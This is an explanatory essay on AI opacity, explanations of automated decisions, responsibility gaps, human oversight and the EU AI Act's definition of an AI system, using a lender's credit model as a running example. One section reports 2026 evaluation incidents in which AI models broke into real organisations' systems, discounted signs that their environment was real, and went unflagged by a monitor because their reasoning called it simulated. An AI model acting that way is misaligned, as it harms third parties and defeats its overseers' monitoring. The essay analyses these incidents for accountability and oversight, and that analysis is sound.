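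This kind of justification would be much easier to understand than a list of weights, but it could be untrue, because a competent writer can find plausible grounds for refusing almost anyone. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* warns that a lender could give a harmless reason for a refusal that really depended on a protected characteristic. The Court of Justice asked for the procedure and principles "actually applied", so someone has to compare the lender's account with what the model does. An auditor can do much of this from outside by changing the factors the lender names, then those it doesn't, and checking whether the score changes.

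Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argued in *Seeing without Knowing* (2018) that people can see a system without being able to understand or govern it. Disclosure achieves little if the people who receive it have no power to act. It can also expose private information, hide important facts among trivial ones, and become outdated when the system changes. They recommend examining the people and institutions involved in a system as well as its code.

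Herrera and Calderón (2025) argue in *Opacity as a Feature, Not a Flaw* that organisations should remove the opacity they can avoid, limit the effects of the rest, and earn trust through audits, appeals and clear responsibility. In one of their illustrations, a welfare agency sends automated refusals without reasons. After an audit, it adds specific grounds, references to the rules and a way to appeal. Applicants can then challenge refusals, although the system is as complex as before.

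However, an institution deserves this trust only if someone in it checks the system. Górski mentions the Dutch childcare benefits cases, in which officials relied on automated risk assessments and treated families unfairly because "computer said so". Applicants who rely on institutions need to know less about the system only because an auditor or official has taken on the work of understanding it.

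### A higher standard than for people?

Human decision-makers are opaque too. John Zerilli and colleagues asked in 2019 whether critics apply a double standard when they demand more transparency from algorithms than from people. Human experts often give explanations that do not match the mental processes behind their judgments, and others rely on them anyway. Górski observes that nobody expects a judge to report which neurons fired. Huang and Grote report that some critics of the right to explanation say it requires more transparency than people get from service industries, public policy or even the best science.

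Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh replied in 2022 that algorithms should meet a higher standard in some situations, and discussed automated transport as an example. In lending, there are reasons for and against a higher standard. If a loan officer says she refused an applicant because of two missed payments, her manager can ask what she would have done about one missed payment and hold her to that answer in later cases. She can also consider information that the application form left out. The weights that LIME calculates for one applicant don't commit anyone to treating the next applicant in a particular way.

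A lender can put the same application through a model a thousand times, changing one detail each time, whereas a loan officer would soon notice the repetition. Overseers can therefore ask for far more testing of a model than of a person, with little extra effort. They also have more reason to, since a fault in a vendor's model affects applicants at every lender that buys the model.

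## Responsibility for outcomes that no one foresaw

If a fault in a vendor's model leads a lender to reject thousands of applicants who would have repaid their loans, those applicants will want to know who is to blame. Assigning blame is part of oversight, and many writers think opacity prevents it because no one could have foreseen the fault.

People usually blame someone for a harm only if she could have prevented it and either foresaw it or could have foreseen it with reasonable care. A driver who has her first seizure at the wheel could not have prevented the resulting crash. A cook whose supplier leaves nuts off a label could not have foreseen a customer's allergic reaction, but ignorance does not excuse a cook who never read the label.

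The lender has some control, since it chose the model, set the cut-off and can shut the system down. Opacity mainly threatens the foresight condition. If nobody can say why an applicant scored 23, it seems nobody could have known in advance that the model would score her wrongly.

### Matthias's responsibility gap

The term "responsibility gap" comes from a 2004 article. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, starts from the ordinary division of responsibility for machines. A manufacturer specifies what a machine will do, and an operator who uses it on those terms accepts responsibility for the results. If someone burns down his house with a candle, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Matthias argues that learning machines upset this arrangement:

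1. It is just to hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which includes knowing the relevant facts.
2. A machine that keeps learning in use changes its own rules, so its maker can neither fully check nor predict its behaviour.
3. Operators often cannot supervise it either, because it has information they lack or works too fast.
4. So, in a growing number of cases, nobody has enough control to be justly held responsible.
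5. Society will not give up these machines, because simpler ones cannot do the same work.

He concludes that society has to find some new way of dealing with such harms, or else blame people unjustly.

One of his examples is a lift system that learns an office tower's traffic patterns. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can reply that the system had changed its own parameters since installation, so nobody could have predicted this delay.

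But the manufacturer may have been able to predict that there would be such delays. Suppose tests show that one ride in a million involves a half-hour wait, and the tower has 10,000 rides a day, or 3.65 million a year. If the delays are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{3{,}650{,}000} \approx 1 - e^{-3.65} \approx 0.97.$$

The manufacturer knows that someone will almost certainly be stranded, though not who. Even without understanding what the system has learned, the manufacturer could add a simple rule that sends a lift to anyone who has waited five minutes.

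Matthias dismisses statistics of this kind in a footnote because they do not rule out errors. That seems too strict, since people blame manufacturers for ignoring known risks even when nobody can predict which customer will suffer. He also concedes that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without adequate warnings. This weakens premise 4 considerably, because someone can lack control over what the lift does and still be to blame for selling it.

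His argument is stronger when nobody has thought of the type of failure. He imagines a robot pet that discovers it can save its battery by galloping, and then runs into a child. If its makers never considered that it might gallop, they have no failure rate to consult.

The scoring model fits premise 2 less well than the lift or the pet does. Its parameters stay fixed between updates, so the vendor can test the same function that will later score applicants. The vendor also controls when the function changes.

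### Many hands

Responsibility can also be unclear when everyone's work is easy to understand. When many people each contribute a little to a harm, it may be hard to find one who did enough, or knew enough, to deserve the blame. The political theorist Dennis Thompson described a similar difficulty with public officials as the problem of "many hands", and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to software in a 1996 article on accountability in computing.

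One of Nissenbaum's examples was the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Investigators later found errors in its code, and inadequate testing and exaggerated confidence in the machine's safety also contributed to the overdoses. Programmers had written the code by hand, so the opacity that comes from the scale of machine learning was not a cause.

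The two problems differ in whether the people involved could have predicted the harm by pooling their knowledge. If they could have, they face Nissenbaum's problem of many hands, and an organisation can address it by giving someone the job of collecting the information and acting on it. If they could not, they face the problem Matthias describes, and a better division of labour will not solve it by itself. An engineer who designs, builds and operates a learning machine alone could face Matthias's problem but not Nissenbaum's.

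Real cases often involve both unpredictable machine learning and many contributors. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, describe an automated car whose behaviour depends on its driver, its manufacturer, several software companies, data from other drivers, and the agencies that set standards, manage traffic and license drivers. Blame was already hard to assign among so many parties, and machine learning makes the car's behaviour harder to predict.

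### Four kinds of responsibility

Someone who asks who is responsible for an accident may want a culprit, an explanation, or a promise that somebody will prevent the next one. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci therefore distinguish four responsibility gaps instead of one. The last column of the table gives an assessment of how much opacity contributes to each.

| Kind of responsibility | What it involves | How a gap can arise | Contribution of opacity |
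|---|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Deserving blame for wrongdoing | Nobody could have predicted or prevented a crash | Substantial, if testing could not have revealed the danger |
| Moral accountability | Explaining one's reasons and actions to others | A doctor cannot explain a diagnosis to a patient | Direct |
| Public accountability | Officials' duty to explain themselves to a public forum | An agency relies on a private contractor's software | Partial, alongside secrecy and outsourcing |
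| Active responsibility | Preventing harm and promoting shared goals | Engineers think social effects are not their concern | Slight |

Opacity affects moral accountability most directly, but people who use opaque systems can still explain part of their decisions. A doctor may be unable to say which features of a scan led to the system's diagnosis, but she can say why she trusted the system, what else she checked, and why she did not order another test.

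Public accountability often fails for reasons that even a perfectly readable program would not fix. Welfare officials who dealt with citizens in person used to have considerable discretion. When an agency automates its decisions, much of that discretion passes to the programmers who translate the law into software and the analysts who choose the data. Few citizens know who these people are. Some work for contractors who don't answer to voters and may refuse to explain their mistakes.

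Active responsibility concerns future events, whereas the other three kinds concern past ones. An engineer can fail to meet it because she does not recognise a duty, or because she recognises it but lacks the skill or motivation to carry it out. Opacity gives such an engineer an additional reason to run tests and set limits, even though it might make her feel helpless.

### Do responsibility gaps exist?

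Some philosophers deny that there is a responsibility gap. *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (Tigard, 2020) argues that responsibility is a flexible practice that can accommodate new technologies. *The risks of autonomous machines* (Hindriks and Veluwenkamp, 2023) holds that a harm is either blameless or the indirect fault of people such as designers, manufacturers or regulators. In its view, the real question is whether a machine's level of risk is morally acceptable.

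Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, leaves open whether responsibility gaps exist but doubts that they matter. He defines a gap as a case in which a system's autonomy leaves nobody responsible for what it does. He imagines an engineer who sends out an unpredictable vehicle without trying to identify the risks, and it injures bystanders. She could not have predicted its exact movements, but she is plainly to blame because she was careless.

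A system's autonomy does not excuse carelessness, let alone malice. A responsibility gap can arise only if everyone took due care and the system caused harm anyway. Königs asks those who believe in such gaps to say when this happens, and why it should trouble anyone.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci fear that people who can escape blame will be less careful about safety. Königs replies that careless people cannot escape blame, so the incentive to be careful remains. Victims could still be compensated, since it may be fair to make someone pay for damage without blaming them.

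Champagne, in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, replies that a responsibility gap that bothers no one makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers no one. The dispute is largely about what "gap" means. Königs had already noted that some philosophers include the need for a culprit in the definition of a gap. He writes that if he accepted that definition, he would simply say that gaps do not exist.

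A more serious objection is that the standard of due care for AI is unsettled. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller compared AI systems with bridges, which occasionally collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions. Society accepts this if the risk is fairly distributed and as low as engineers can make it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some blameless accidents are acceptable, but point out that bridge builders have established standards of care, while lawyers are still debating the standards for AI.

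This partly answers Königs's first challenge. Gaps are most likely when a system is new, its developers have been conscientious, and there is no agreement yet on which tests a conscientious developer should run. They should shrink as people learn from failures, because a harm that nobody could have foreseen at first may be the result of negligence if it keeps happening.

Königs also considers only blame, so his argument does not show that the other three gaps are harmless. For example, Robert Sparrow had argued that using autonomous weapons is disrespectful if no one can be responsible for the deaths they cause. Königs replies that an army could show respect in other ways, such as building monuments or, better still, avoiding civilian deaths. But the family of a dead civilian may want to know who approved the attack and why, and they cannot learn this from a monument.

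### The test incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, several AI companies had to decide who was responsible for unforeseen harm. Before releasing a model, Anthropic tests whether it can break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. An outside firm, Irregular, built some of the test environments. Claude's instructions said it was in a simulation with no internet access, but it did have access, and in three incidents Claude models entered the systems of real organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between the two firms. Neither firm knew about the connection until Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in July.

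Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from Meta and OpenAI, like Anthropic's, compromised outside organisations during tests with Irregular, and that the companies pointed to a misconfiguration.

Either Anthropic or Irregular could have found the open connection by checking before the tests began, without understanding anything about the model. In one exercise, Irregular had also given the fictional target a name that matched a real website, which a quick search would have shown. The organisations that Claude attacked had no such opportunity, and those that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusion.

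This part of the story is a problem of many hands, because the two firms together had all the access they needed to find the mistake, but neither checked thoroughly enough. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It had also neglected evaluations in its monitoring, especially those run by other firms. Anthropic had deliberately removed some of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do, which made a sealed environment even more important. Kroll, who thinks opacity excuses no one, could point to that decision without examining the models' parameters.

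It is harder to say whether anyone could have foreseen what the models did once they were online. In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, because the models had mostly written that the systems they found were part of the simulation. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, and changed its assessment, concluding that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had recklessly pursued their tasks. It also acknowledged that it should not have based such strong claims about Claude's beliefs on what Claude wrote.

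Anthropic had already reported milder forms of both tendencies in earlier models, so it knew such behaviour was possible. Its audits before release did not reveal how severe the behaviour could be. They had never included a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real and had no permitted solution.

After the incidents, the researchers built such an exercise and ran it 150 times with Claude Mythos 5, the model involved in the case that worried them most. The model took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of the runs. Two newer models did so in about a third of theirs. These rates probably exaggerate the danger, since an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour and the environment really was a simulation. Still, the experiment shows that testers could have detected the tendency without knowing its cause. Nobody foresaw it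 because nobody thought of the right test. Whether that was careless depends on what a competent developer would have thought of at the time.

Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them with exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible. The company chose the version without the exercises because it suspected that they made the model lazy and because employees found that version more usable. Tests showed that the chosen version behaved slightly worse, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Anthropic now calls leaving the exercises out a mistake that resulted from imperfect information. Nobody can trace the effect of the exercises through the model's parameters, but an investigator can use the test results from that time to judge whether the choice was reasonable.

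The open connection shows little sign of a culpability gap, since ordinary care would have prevented the harm. A culpability gap is more plausible for the models' persistence. There is certainly a gap in moral accountability, because Anthropic can explain to the affected organisations how the models got online but found no single root cause for their biased reasoning.

An independent investigation may improve the explanation. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has agreed to conduct one, with wide access to records and to employees, who may share confidential information. This resembles public accountability, although Anthropic is a private company. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci adopt the legal scholar Mark Bovens's definition of public accountability, which requires a forum that can ask questions and pass judgement, and an actor who may face consequences. METR can ask questions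 and pass judgement, but Anthropic does not mention any power to impose consequences in its description of the agreement.

Anthropic said it would approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". Its new rules require outside testers to verify that an environment is sealed before every evaluation, tell the model what is out of bounds, and monitor it continuously. In Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's terms, the company accepted active responsibility before culpability was settled.

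### Using a system one does not understand

A person who uses an opaque system usually had no part in designing or testing it, but she may have to answer for the results. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) considers what responsible use requires of military commanders. It draws on Aristotle's idea of practical wisdom, the ability to see what matters and respond well when no rule settles the question. For instance, a targeting system may correctly identify an enemy soldier but miss that he is bathing, a fact that might make a human hesitate to shoot.

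They hold that a commander should use an opaque system only if she has a good reason. The main reason they discuss is that people have a limited capacity for judgement and make bad decisions when tired or overloaded. Suppose a commander can handle the present threats but expects to be overwhelmed if the enemy opens another front. She should first look for simpler systems, or for colleagues with time to spare. If there are none, she may delegate a narrow task, such as intercepting incoming missiles, to an opaque system and limit where and when it operates. If she knows too little about the system to choose sensible limits, she should not use it.

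Wood and Rebera also think that users can learn how a system behaves without understanding how it works, much as a skilled handler knows an animal. This is plausible for failures that occur often enough to notice. Familiarity helps much less with rare failures, and an update can make it outdated, as Hatherley's doctors found.

Another difficulty with relying on a commander's assessment of her own limits is that exhaustion impairs the judgement she needs to recognise it. Wood and Rebera partly address this by asking her to plan for overload before it happens, and by having superiors withhold such systems from people who lack the necessary character. But they maintain that good judgement cannot be fully reduced to rules, which makes it hard for an investigator to tell a wise decision from a lucky one. A commander could help the investigator by recording what she knew about the system, which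 alternatives she considered, and why she chose her limits.

### Doubts about the human in the loop

Organisations often try to keep someone responsible by requiring a "human in the loop" to approve the system's actions before it can proceed. A human "on the loop" only supervises and can intervene. Wood and Rebera warn that neither arrangement ensures real control. The person may not understand the system, may be too slow to stop it, or may trust it too readily, a habit known as automation bias.

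Suppose a lender requires an employee to approve every refusal and gives her 400 files in an eight-hour day. She has 72 seconds for each, which is hardly enough to read an application, let alone question a score. If she approves a mistaken refusal, she has formal control but little chance of foreseeing the error. Giving her more time would help but would reduce the savings that led the lender to automate. Matthias similarly argued that nobody would need a machine to diagnose cancer in places with no pathologist if an expert could check every diagnosis.

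Another machine could do the checking without getting tired, but it may have weaknesses of its own. When Anthropic tested one of its automated monitors on the record of the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning described the environment as simulated. Once researchers removed that reasoning, the monitor flagged about half.

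Financial regulators have also begun to question keeping a human in the loop as a way to govern AI. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, May 2026) reported that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, suggested it was more important to retain overall accountability.

For the lender, this could mean making a senior manager answerable for the whole lending process. She cannot foresee which applicants the model will misjudge, but she can find out how often it makes mistakes and how many of them her staff catch. She can give employees fewer files to review, demand better tests from the vendor, or stop using the model. If she has neither the figures nor the authority to act on them, making her accountable only gives the lender a scapegoat.

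## Defining which systems are overseen

A manager responsible for a lender's use of AI needs a list of the systems this includes. The neural network that scores applicants clearly belongs on it, but the spreadsheet that calculates repayments and the old COBOL program that passes on the applicants' data are less clear cases.

In *What Is Computer Ethics?* (1985), Moor argued that computers let people do new things for which there is often no policy, or only one that fits badly. He called this a policy vacuum. Stealing an office computer doesn't create one, because people already know what to think about burglary. Moor thought that applying an ethical theory would seldom fill a policy vacuum, because people are also confused about what they are dealing with. If lawmakers want to protect computer programs from copying, for example, they first have to decide whether a program is the expression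 of an idea, which copyright protects; a process, which patents protect; or just an idea, which nobody can own. They must also decide whether the version a machine runs is a copy of the version a programmer wrote. Until they do, nobody can say whether two firms are selling the same program.

Moor argued that computers are "logically malleable", meaning that they can do anything people can describe in terms of inputs, outputs and the logical steps between them. A regulator who knows only that a machine is a computer therefore knows almost nothing about what it does, and the same is true of AI.

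Many hidden operations occur in software outside AI. Moor's examples came from ordinary programs. A bank's programmer secretly paid himself the fractions of a cent left over when the bank rounded off interest. American Airlines' reservation program, SABRE, sometimes suggested the company's own flights when better ones were available. People wrote all of the programs in his examples, and only one, the computer proof of the four-colour theorem, is opaque in a way that resembles a neural network.

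### What a definition can settle

A definition of "AI system" determines which programs a law or company policy covers. It also helps assign duties, since a law can set different requirements for the vendor that sells an AI system and the lender that uses it. A definition also makes cases comparable. If one bank counts its spreadsheets as AI systems and another does not, a regulator learns little from comparing their totals.

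Mökander, Sheth and colleagues (2023) report in *The Switch, the Ladder, and the Matrix* that organisations often cannot produce an inventory of their AI systems because they have no procedure for deciding what to include. In interviews that two of these researchers conducted for an earlier case study, managers and software developers named this as one of the main obstacles to governing AI.

Classifying a model as an AI system does not explain how it works. After a lawyer has established that the scoring model is an AI system, the vendor still doesn't know why the applicant scored 23. The European Union's definition does not require a system to be opaque. Volkswagen hid its emissions software effectively, but the software would probably not count as an AI system because engineers wrote its rules. A decision tree learned from past loans probably would count, even if it were short enough for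 an applicant to read.

### The seven elements of the EU definition

Article 3(1) of the EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, defines an AI system in wording close to that used by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The OECD notes in a separate sentence that systems vary in how autonomous and adaptive they are, whereas the Act includes both properties in the definition itself.

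In February 2025, the European Commission (2025), the EU's executive, published guidelines that divide the definition of an AI system into seven elements. The final version, *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (European Commission, 2025), followed in July and has the same seven elements. The last column of the table gives an assessment of how much each element excludes.

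| Element | The Commission's reading | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-based | Runs on hardware and software | No computer program |
| Autonomy | Can produce an output that no person controls by hand or specifies exactly | Very little, since a person may still type in the inputs |
| Adaptiveness | May go on learning after release | Nothing, since it is optional |
| Objectives | Has goals, either stated (such as minimising an error) or implicit in its data or behaviour | Very little |
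| Inference | Developers built it with machine learning, or with techniques that reason from encoded knowledge | Most ordinary software |
| Outputs | Produces predictions, content, recommendations or decisions | Little that a lender would worry about |
| Influence | Its outputs can affect physical objects or digital environments | Very little |

Whether a system meets the definition depends almost entirely on inference. The Commission places inference mainly in the building phase, when a system derives a model from data, and does not require every element of the definition to be present throughout a system's life. The lender's neural network therefore qualifies, although it stopped learning before the lender bought it.

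The European Commission's guidelines on what counts as an AI system are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the EU AI Act authoritatively. The Commission does not list every system that qualifies, because it wants each one assessed on its own features. The law firm Reed Smith observes in *European Commission publishes guidelines on the definition of an AI system* that this keeps the definition adaptable but gives organisations less legal certainty.

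In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through a law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The text from the Council of the European Union (2026) changes what counts as a safety component and adds definitions of small and medium-sized firms, but keeps the definition of an AI system. That definition has applied since 2 February 2025, together with the Act's bans on certain practices. The rules for high-risk systems, which matter most to a lender, were due to apply from August 2026. The EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It did so partly because the technical standards were late. Only one had appeared by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated that month.

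### A regression, a rulebook and an agent

Under the seven elements alone, a logistic regression that scores borrowers is an AI system. It learns from past loans labelled with the correct outcome, which fits the European Commission's description of supervised learning. It minimises an explicit error and outputs a prediction. But the Commission's guidelines also exclude systems that improve or speed up established optimisation methods, "such as linear or logistic regression methods", because they do no more than basic data processing. The Commission adds that many years of use may be a sign of such a system, and banks have used logistic regression for decades.

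This seems best read narrowly, as excluding only systems that help computers calculate faster, though a lender's lawyers could argue from it that no logistic regression is an AI system. The Commission's examples are of the narrower kind, such as a weather simulation with learned shortcuts for the physics of clouds. The Commission also describes basic data processing as involving no "learning, reasoning or modelling" at any stage, whereas a logistic regression learns. Its example of supervised learning is a spam filter, and Burrell's spam filter computed a weighted sum of words, just as a logistic regression does with its inputs.

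William Fry's *High-Risk AI in Financial Services*, a law firm's summary of later draft guidelines, notes that credit-scoring models for consumer loans and mortgages are high-risk. But this category covers only AI systems. If the lawyers are right that a logistic regression is not an AI system, a lender could escape all the Act's duties by using one. The logistic regression that Alcarva tested still treated a marginalised group worse.

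Only some systems that use hand-written rules count as AI. The Act's preamble excludes systems that carry out operations using rules "defined solely by natural persons", such as a program that refuses anyone whose debts exceed 40 per cent of income. But the Commission includes expert systems, such as early programs for medical diagnosis, which apply human specialists' knowledge encoded as rules. Unlike the excluded systems, they have an inference engine, software that combines rules to reach conclusions.

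Suppose a lender's experts write down three rules:

1. An applicant who is on probation at work has an insecure income.
2. An applicant with an insecure income needs a guarantor.
3. The lender refuses anyone who needs a guarantor and has none.

An inference engine would derive the rule that the lender must refuse an applicant who is on probation and has no guarantor, although nobody wrote that rule. A programmer could write ordinary code that checks the same three conditions in turn and refuses exactly the same people. Under the Commission's approach, the engine is probably AI and the code probably isn't, though the distinction is unlikely to matter to applicants. The Commission's own examples do not settle the boundary. It lists search methods among AI techniques but excludes a chess program that searches through possible moves, and it also mentions "non-AI medical device expert systems".

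Courts have already faced cases near this boundary. Inside Global Tech's *CJEU Receives Questions on the AI Act Relating to Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes a Bulgarian telephone customer with unpaid bills who argued that the company's automatic calculation of fees was subject to the Act's right to an explanation. In November 2024, the Sofia District Court referred questions about it to the Court of Justice. If the company's program only applied a tariff that people had written, the Commission's guidelines suggest that it was not AI, even if the bill was hard to understand.

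An agent easily satisfies all seven elements, but it is hard to say where the system ends. Suppose a lender builds one from a general-purpose language model and gives it a calculator, access to a credit bureau's database and the ability to send emails. The language model falls under a separate chapter of the Act, and the calculator alone is ordinary software. A developer might also split the agent into small programs for summarising files, ranking them and drafting refusals, and argue that each does only a minor preparatory task.

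The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would treat several AI systems, including agents, as one system where they together influence a decision about someone. The stated purpose is to stop developers from avoiding the rules through how they design their systems. A function that is truly separable and doesn't affect the decision would not count as part of the combined system.

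Duties may then shift from one company to another. A bank that turns a general-purpose agent into a credit scorer takes on the duties of a provider, the Act's term for whoever develops a system or puts it on the market. Under the text from the Council of the European Union, the original provider must generally tell the new one about known limitations and ways the system fails, and give it access for testing. This gives the bank a right to information it would otherwise have to bargain for, though it does not make the agent easier to understand.

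### The switch, the ladder and the matrix

Article 3(1) sorts systems into those that count as AI and those that don't. Mökander and colleagues call this kind of classification a switch and compare it with a ladder, which ranks systems by risk, and a matrix, which describes them along several dimensions. They judge each by whether it fits its purpose, whether non-experts can apply it, and whether it will last as technology changes.

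A switch needs conditions that people can answer with yes or no. The IEEE, an engineers' association, defined an AI system in 2020 partly by its ability to adapt to its context. The lender's neural network meets the EU's definition but might not meet the IEEE's, because its parameters stay fixed between updates. AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group, included "the entire political and economic environment" around a system in its definition. Mökander and colleagues accept that this encourages people to look at everything that matters, but point out that a company cannot use it to decide which systems its policy covers.

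In 2018, Germany's Data Ethics Commission proposed sorting systems into five levels according to the severity and likelihood of harm. Systems with negligible potential for harm would need no special measures. The second level would require transparency, the third approval before use, and the fourth a live connection that lets supervisors monitor the system constantly. Systems at the fifth level would be banned. The lender's model probably belongs at the third level, since a wrongful refusal can do significant damage but rarely ruins anyone.

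A lending model's risk category could change without any change to the model. If the model wrongly refuses one applicant in 50, it harms 20 people a year at a small lender with 1,000 annual applicants. If the vendor sells the same model to 100 such lenders, it harms 2,000 people a year.

The AI Act sets a system's risk level according to its use. The lender's model is high-risk because it assesses the creditworthiness of individuals. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) explains that a system that calculates how much capital a bank must hold against the same people's loans is usually not high-risk, unless the bank also intends to use it to score those people. The European Commission reasons that a human reviewer doesn't change what a system is for, so the lender cannot lower the risk level by having an employee approve each refusal.

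For a matrix, Mökander and colleagues use the OECD's 2022 framework, which has four main dimensions. The lender's model might look like this:

| Dimension | The lender's model | What an overseer might do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Consumer credit; loan officers use it, and applicants cannot avoid it | Provide a way to appeal |
| Data and input | Application forms and credit bureau files; trained only on people who received loans | Check files for errors, and test on some applicants the lender would normally refuse |
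| AI model | Neural network with fixed parameters between updates | Keep old versions and test each new one |
| Task and output | A probability of default, which triggers a refusal above 20 per cent | Compare refusals across groups |

This is far more useful than "yes" or "high-risk", because each entry gives the overseer something to act on. But it takes a lot of work, and the dimensions affect each other. A hospital is a critical setting, for example, but its program for recording staff hours may not be critical. The OECD also divides each dimension further. Ten subdivisions with three possible values each would give $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ combinations, which is too many to write a rule for each, and new technology would soon require more values.

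Mökander and colleagues conclude that no method does best on all their criteria. The switch is simple but tends to cover too much or too little. The ladder concentrates effort on the worst risks and doesn't depend on a particular technology, but it requires someone to estimate the risks first, and people inside a company have reasons to estimate low. Executives who want to cut costs do not welcome warnings, and developers may fear that a high rating will end their project. The matrix is the most informative and the most expensive.

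Organisations can combine these methods. Mökander and colleagues noted that the 2021 draft of the AI Act used a switch to decide what it covered and a ladder to decide what to require. The Omnibus has since added something like a matrix, a list of codes for the bodies that check high-risk systems before sale. Separate codes cover the type of product, biometric uses and the underlying technology, so authorities can tell whether a body is competent to assess a particular system.

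### Objections to defining AI

The 2021 draft covered software developed with machine learning, logic-based or statistical approaches, which could include much ordinary data analysis. Critics of this breadth worry about cost, and Mökander and colleagues cite a Centre for Data Innovation estimate that the draft would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years, though they doubt that anyone can be so precise. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, still finds that the Act regulates too much and demands too much of high-risk systems, and sees the Omnibus as a way to buy time.

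A broad definition adds little burden, however, if few duties follow from it. The European Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to face no requirements under the Act. Raposo's complaint about the demands on high-risk systems is about the Act's risk tiers, and a narrower definition of AI would address it poorly. It might exempt the lender's logistic regression from the rules but leave the duties on its neural network as heavy as before.

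Any definition of AI is also too narrow for someone concerned mainly with biased or hidden decisions. SABRE, for example, steered customers towards American Airlines' flights using rules that people had written. Defenders of the Act can reply that competition and consumer law deal with programs like SABRE, and that a law on AI need not cover every bad program. This is fair where such laws exist and somebody enforces them.

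The risk tiers also have gaps. Under the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems, a system that assesses a baker's personal finances can be high-risk if she borrows as a sole trader. If she turns the bakery into a company and the lender assesses her as the backer of the company's loan, that assessment falls outside the high-risk category, even though the system may use the same information about her.

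Definitions that name techniques go out of date, which is one reason to prefer the Act's final wording to the 2021 list. The Commission has partly reintroduced the problem by treating long use as a sign that a system may not be AI, because any successful technique, including neural networks, will eventually have been in use for many years.

Mökander and colleagues expected ranking systems by risk (the "ladder") to last better than a binary definition of AI (the "switch"). The definition of an AI system could accommodate chatbots without difficulty, but general-purpose models were hard to rank because they have no single use. The EU's 2021 proposal ranked systems by risk. According to European Parliament Research, lawmakers later added a separate chapter that regulates general-purpose models according to what they can do.

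Companies can also game a classification that depends on what they say a system is for. Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026) advises providers to word their advertising, contracts and instructions carefully and to avoid promoting high-risk uses they do not want to be responsible for. The law firm adds that even foreseeable misuse does not by itself become part of a system's intended purpose. A vendor could therefore sell a "customer insight tool", say nothing about credit, and leave the lenders who use it for scoring to take on the duties.

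The Omnibus contains a rule that is harder to evade, a ban on AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026. It covers systems intended for this purpose and any system whose design makes such images a foreseeable and repeatable result, unless the provider has taken reasonable measures to prevent them. A provider therefore cannot avoid the ban by leaving the purpose out of its advertising. Testers can check the safeguards by trying to produce the images, which doesn't require understanding the model. A similar rule for credit scoring would be difficult to write, because almost any general-purpose model can produce a score if asked.

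### Regulating decisions without defining AI

Mökander and colleagues suggest that regulators might do better to stop trying to define AI across all sectors. People also make biased and inconsistent decisions, and some ethical conflicts are inherent in the decision, whether a person or a machine makes it. On this view, regulators should set standards for decisions about credit or parole and apply them to any process that produces those decisions.

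Some laws already regulate decisions without defining AI. The US duty to give refused borrowers specific reasons applies whether a person, a formula or a neural network refused them. The GDPR restricts fully automated decisions about people. EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI* recalls how the Court of Justice applied the GDPR to SCHUFA, a German credit agency, in 2023. SCHUFA only calculated a probability, and a bank then decided whether to lend. Without needing to ask what kind of model SCHUFA used, the court held that calculating the probability was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it.

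The DZI case shows why defining oversight by a court's reliance on a system may be better than using a list of uses. In a dispute between two Bulgarian insurers, a court-appointed expert prepared a report with software that produces automated results and may contain AI. The court asked the Court of Justice, among other things, whether the software is a high-risk system. The Act's list covers systems that judicial authorities, or others on their behalf, use to interpret facts and law. An expert is not a judicial authority, so a literal reading of the list probably leaves the software out. But an error in the software's result may lead to a wrong judgment, no matter who used the software. The commentary on the case suggests borrowing from SCHUFA and asking how strongly the court draws on the result.

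Regulating decisions still requires a threshold for how much a decision must rely on a model. A lender whose loan officers overrule two of every 100 scores surely draws strongly on the model, but lawyers will argue about whether that is still true if the officers overrule 30. That argument would at least concern how much the score affects applicants, which is more relevant than whether logistic regression is too old to count as AI.

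A stronger reason to keep some definition of the technology is that different techniques need different checks. The AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to meet quality standards for their training data, but for systems that involve no training, the standards apply only to test data. A regulator who looked only at a lender's decisions would have no reason to ask about training data. General-purpose models also reach the public before anyone has chosen a particular use for them, so rules about uses require little of their developers before release.

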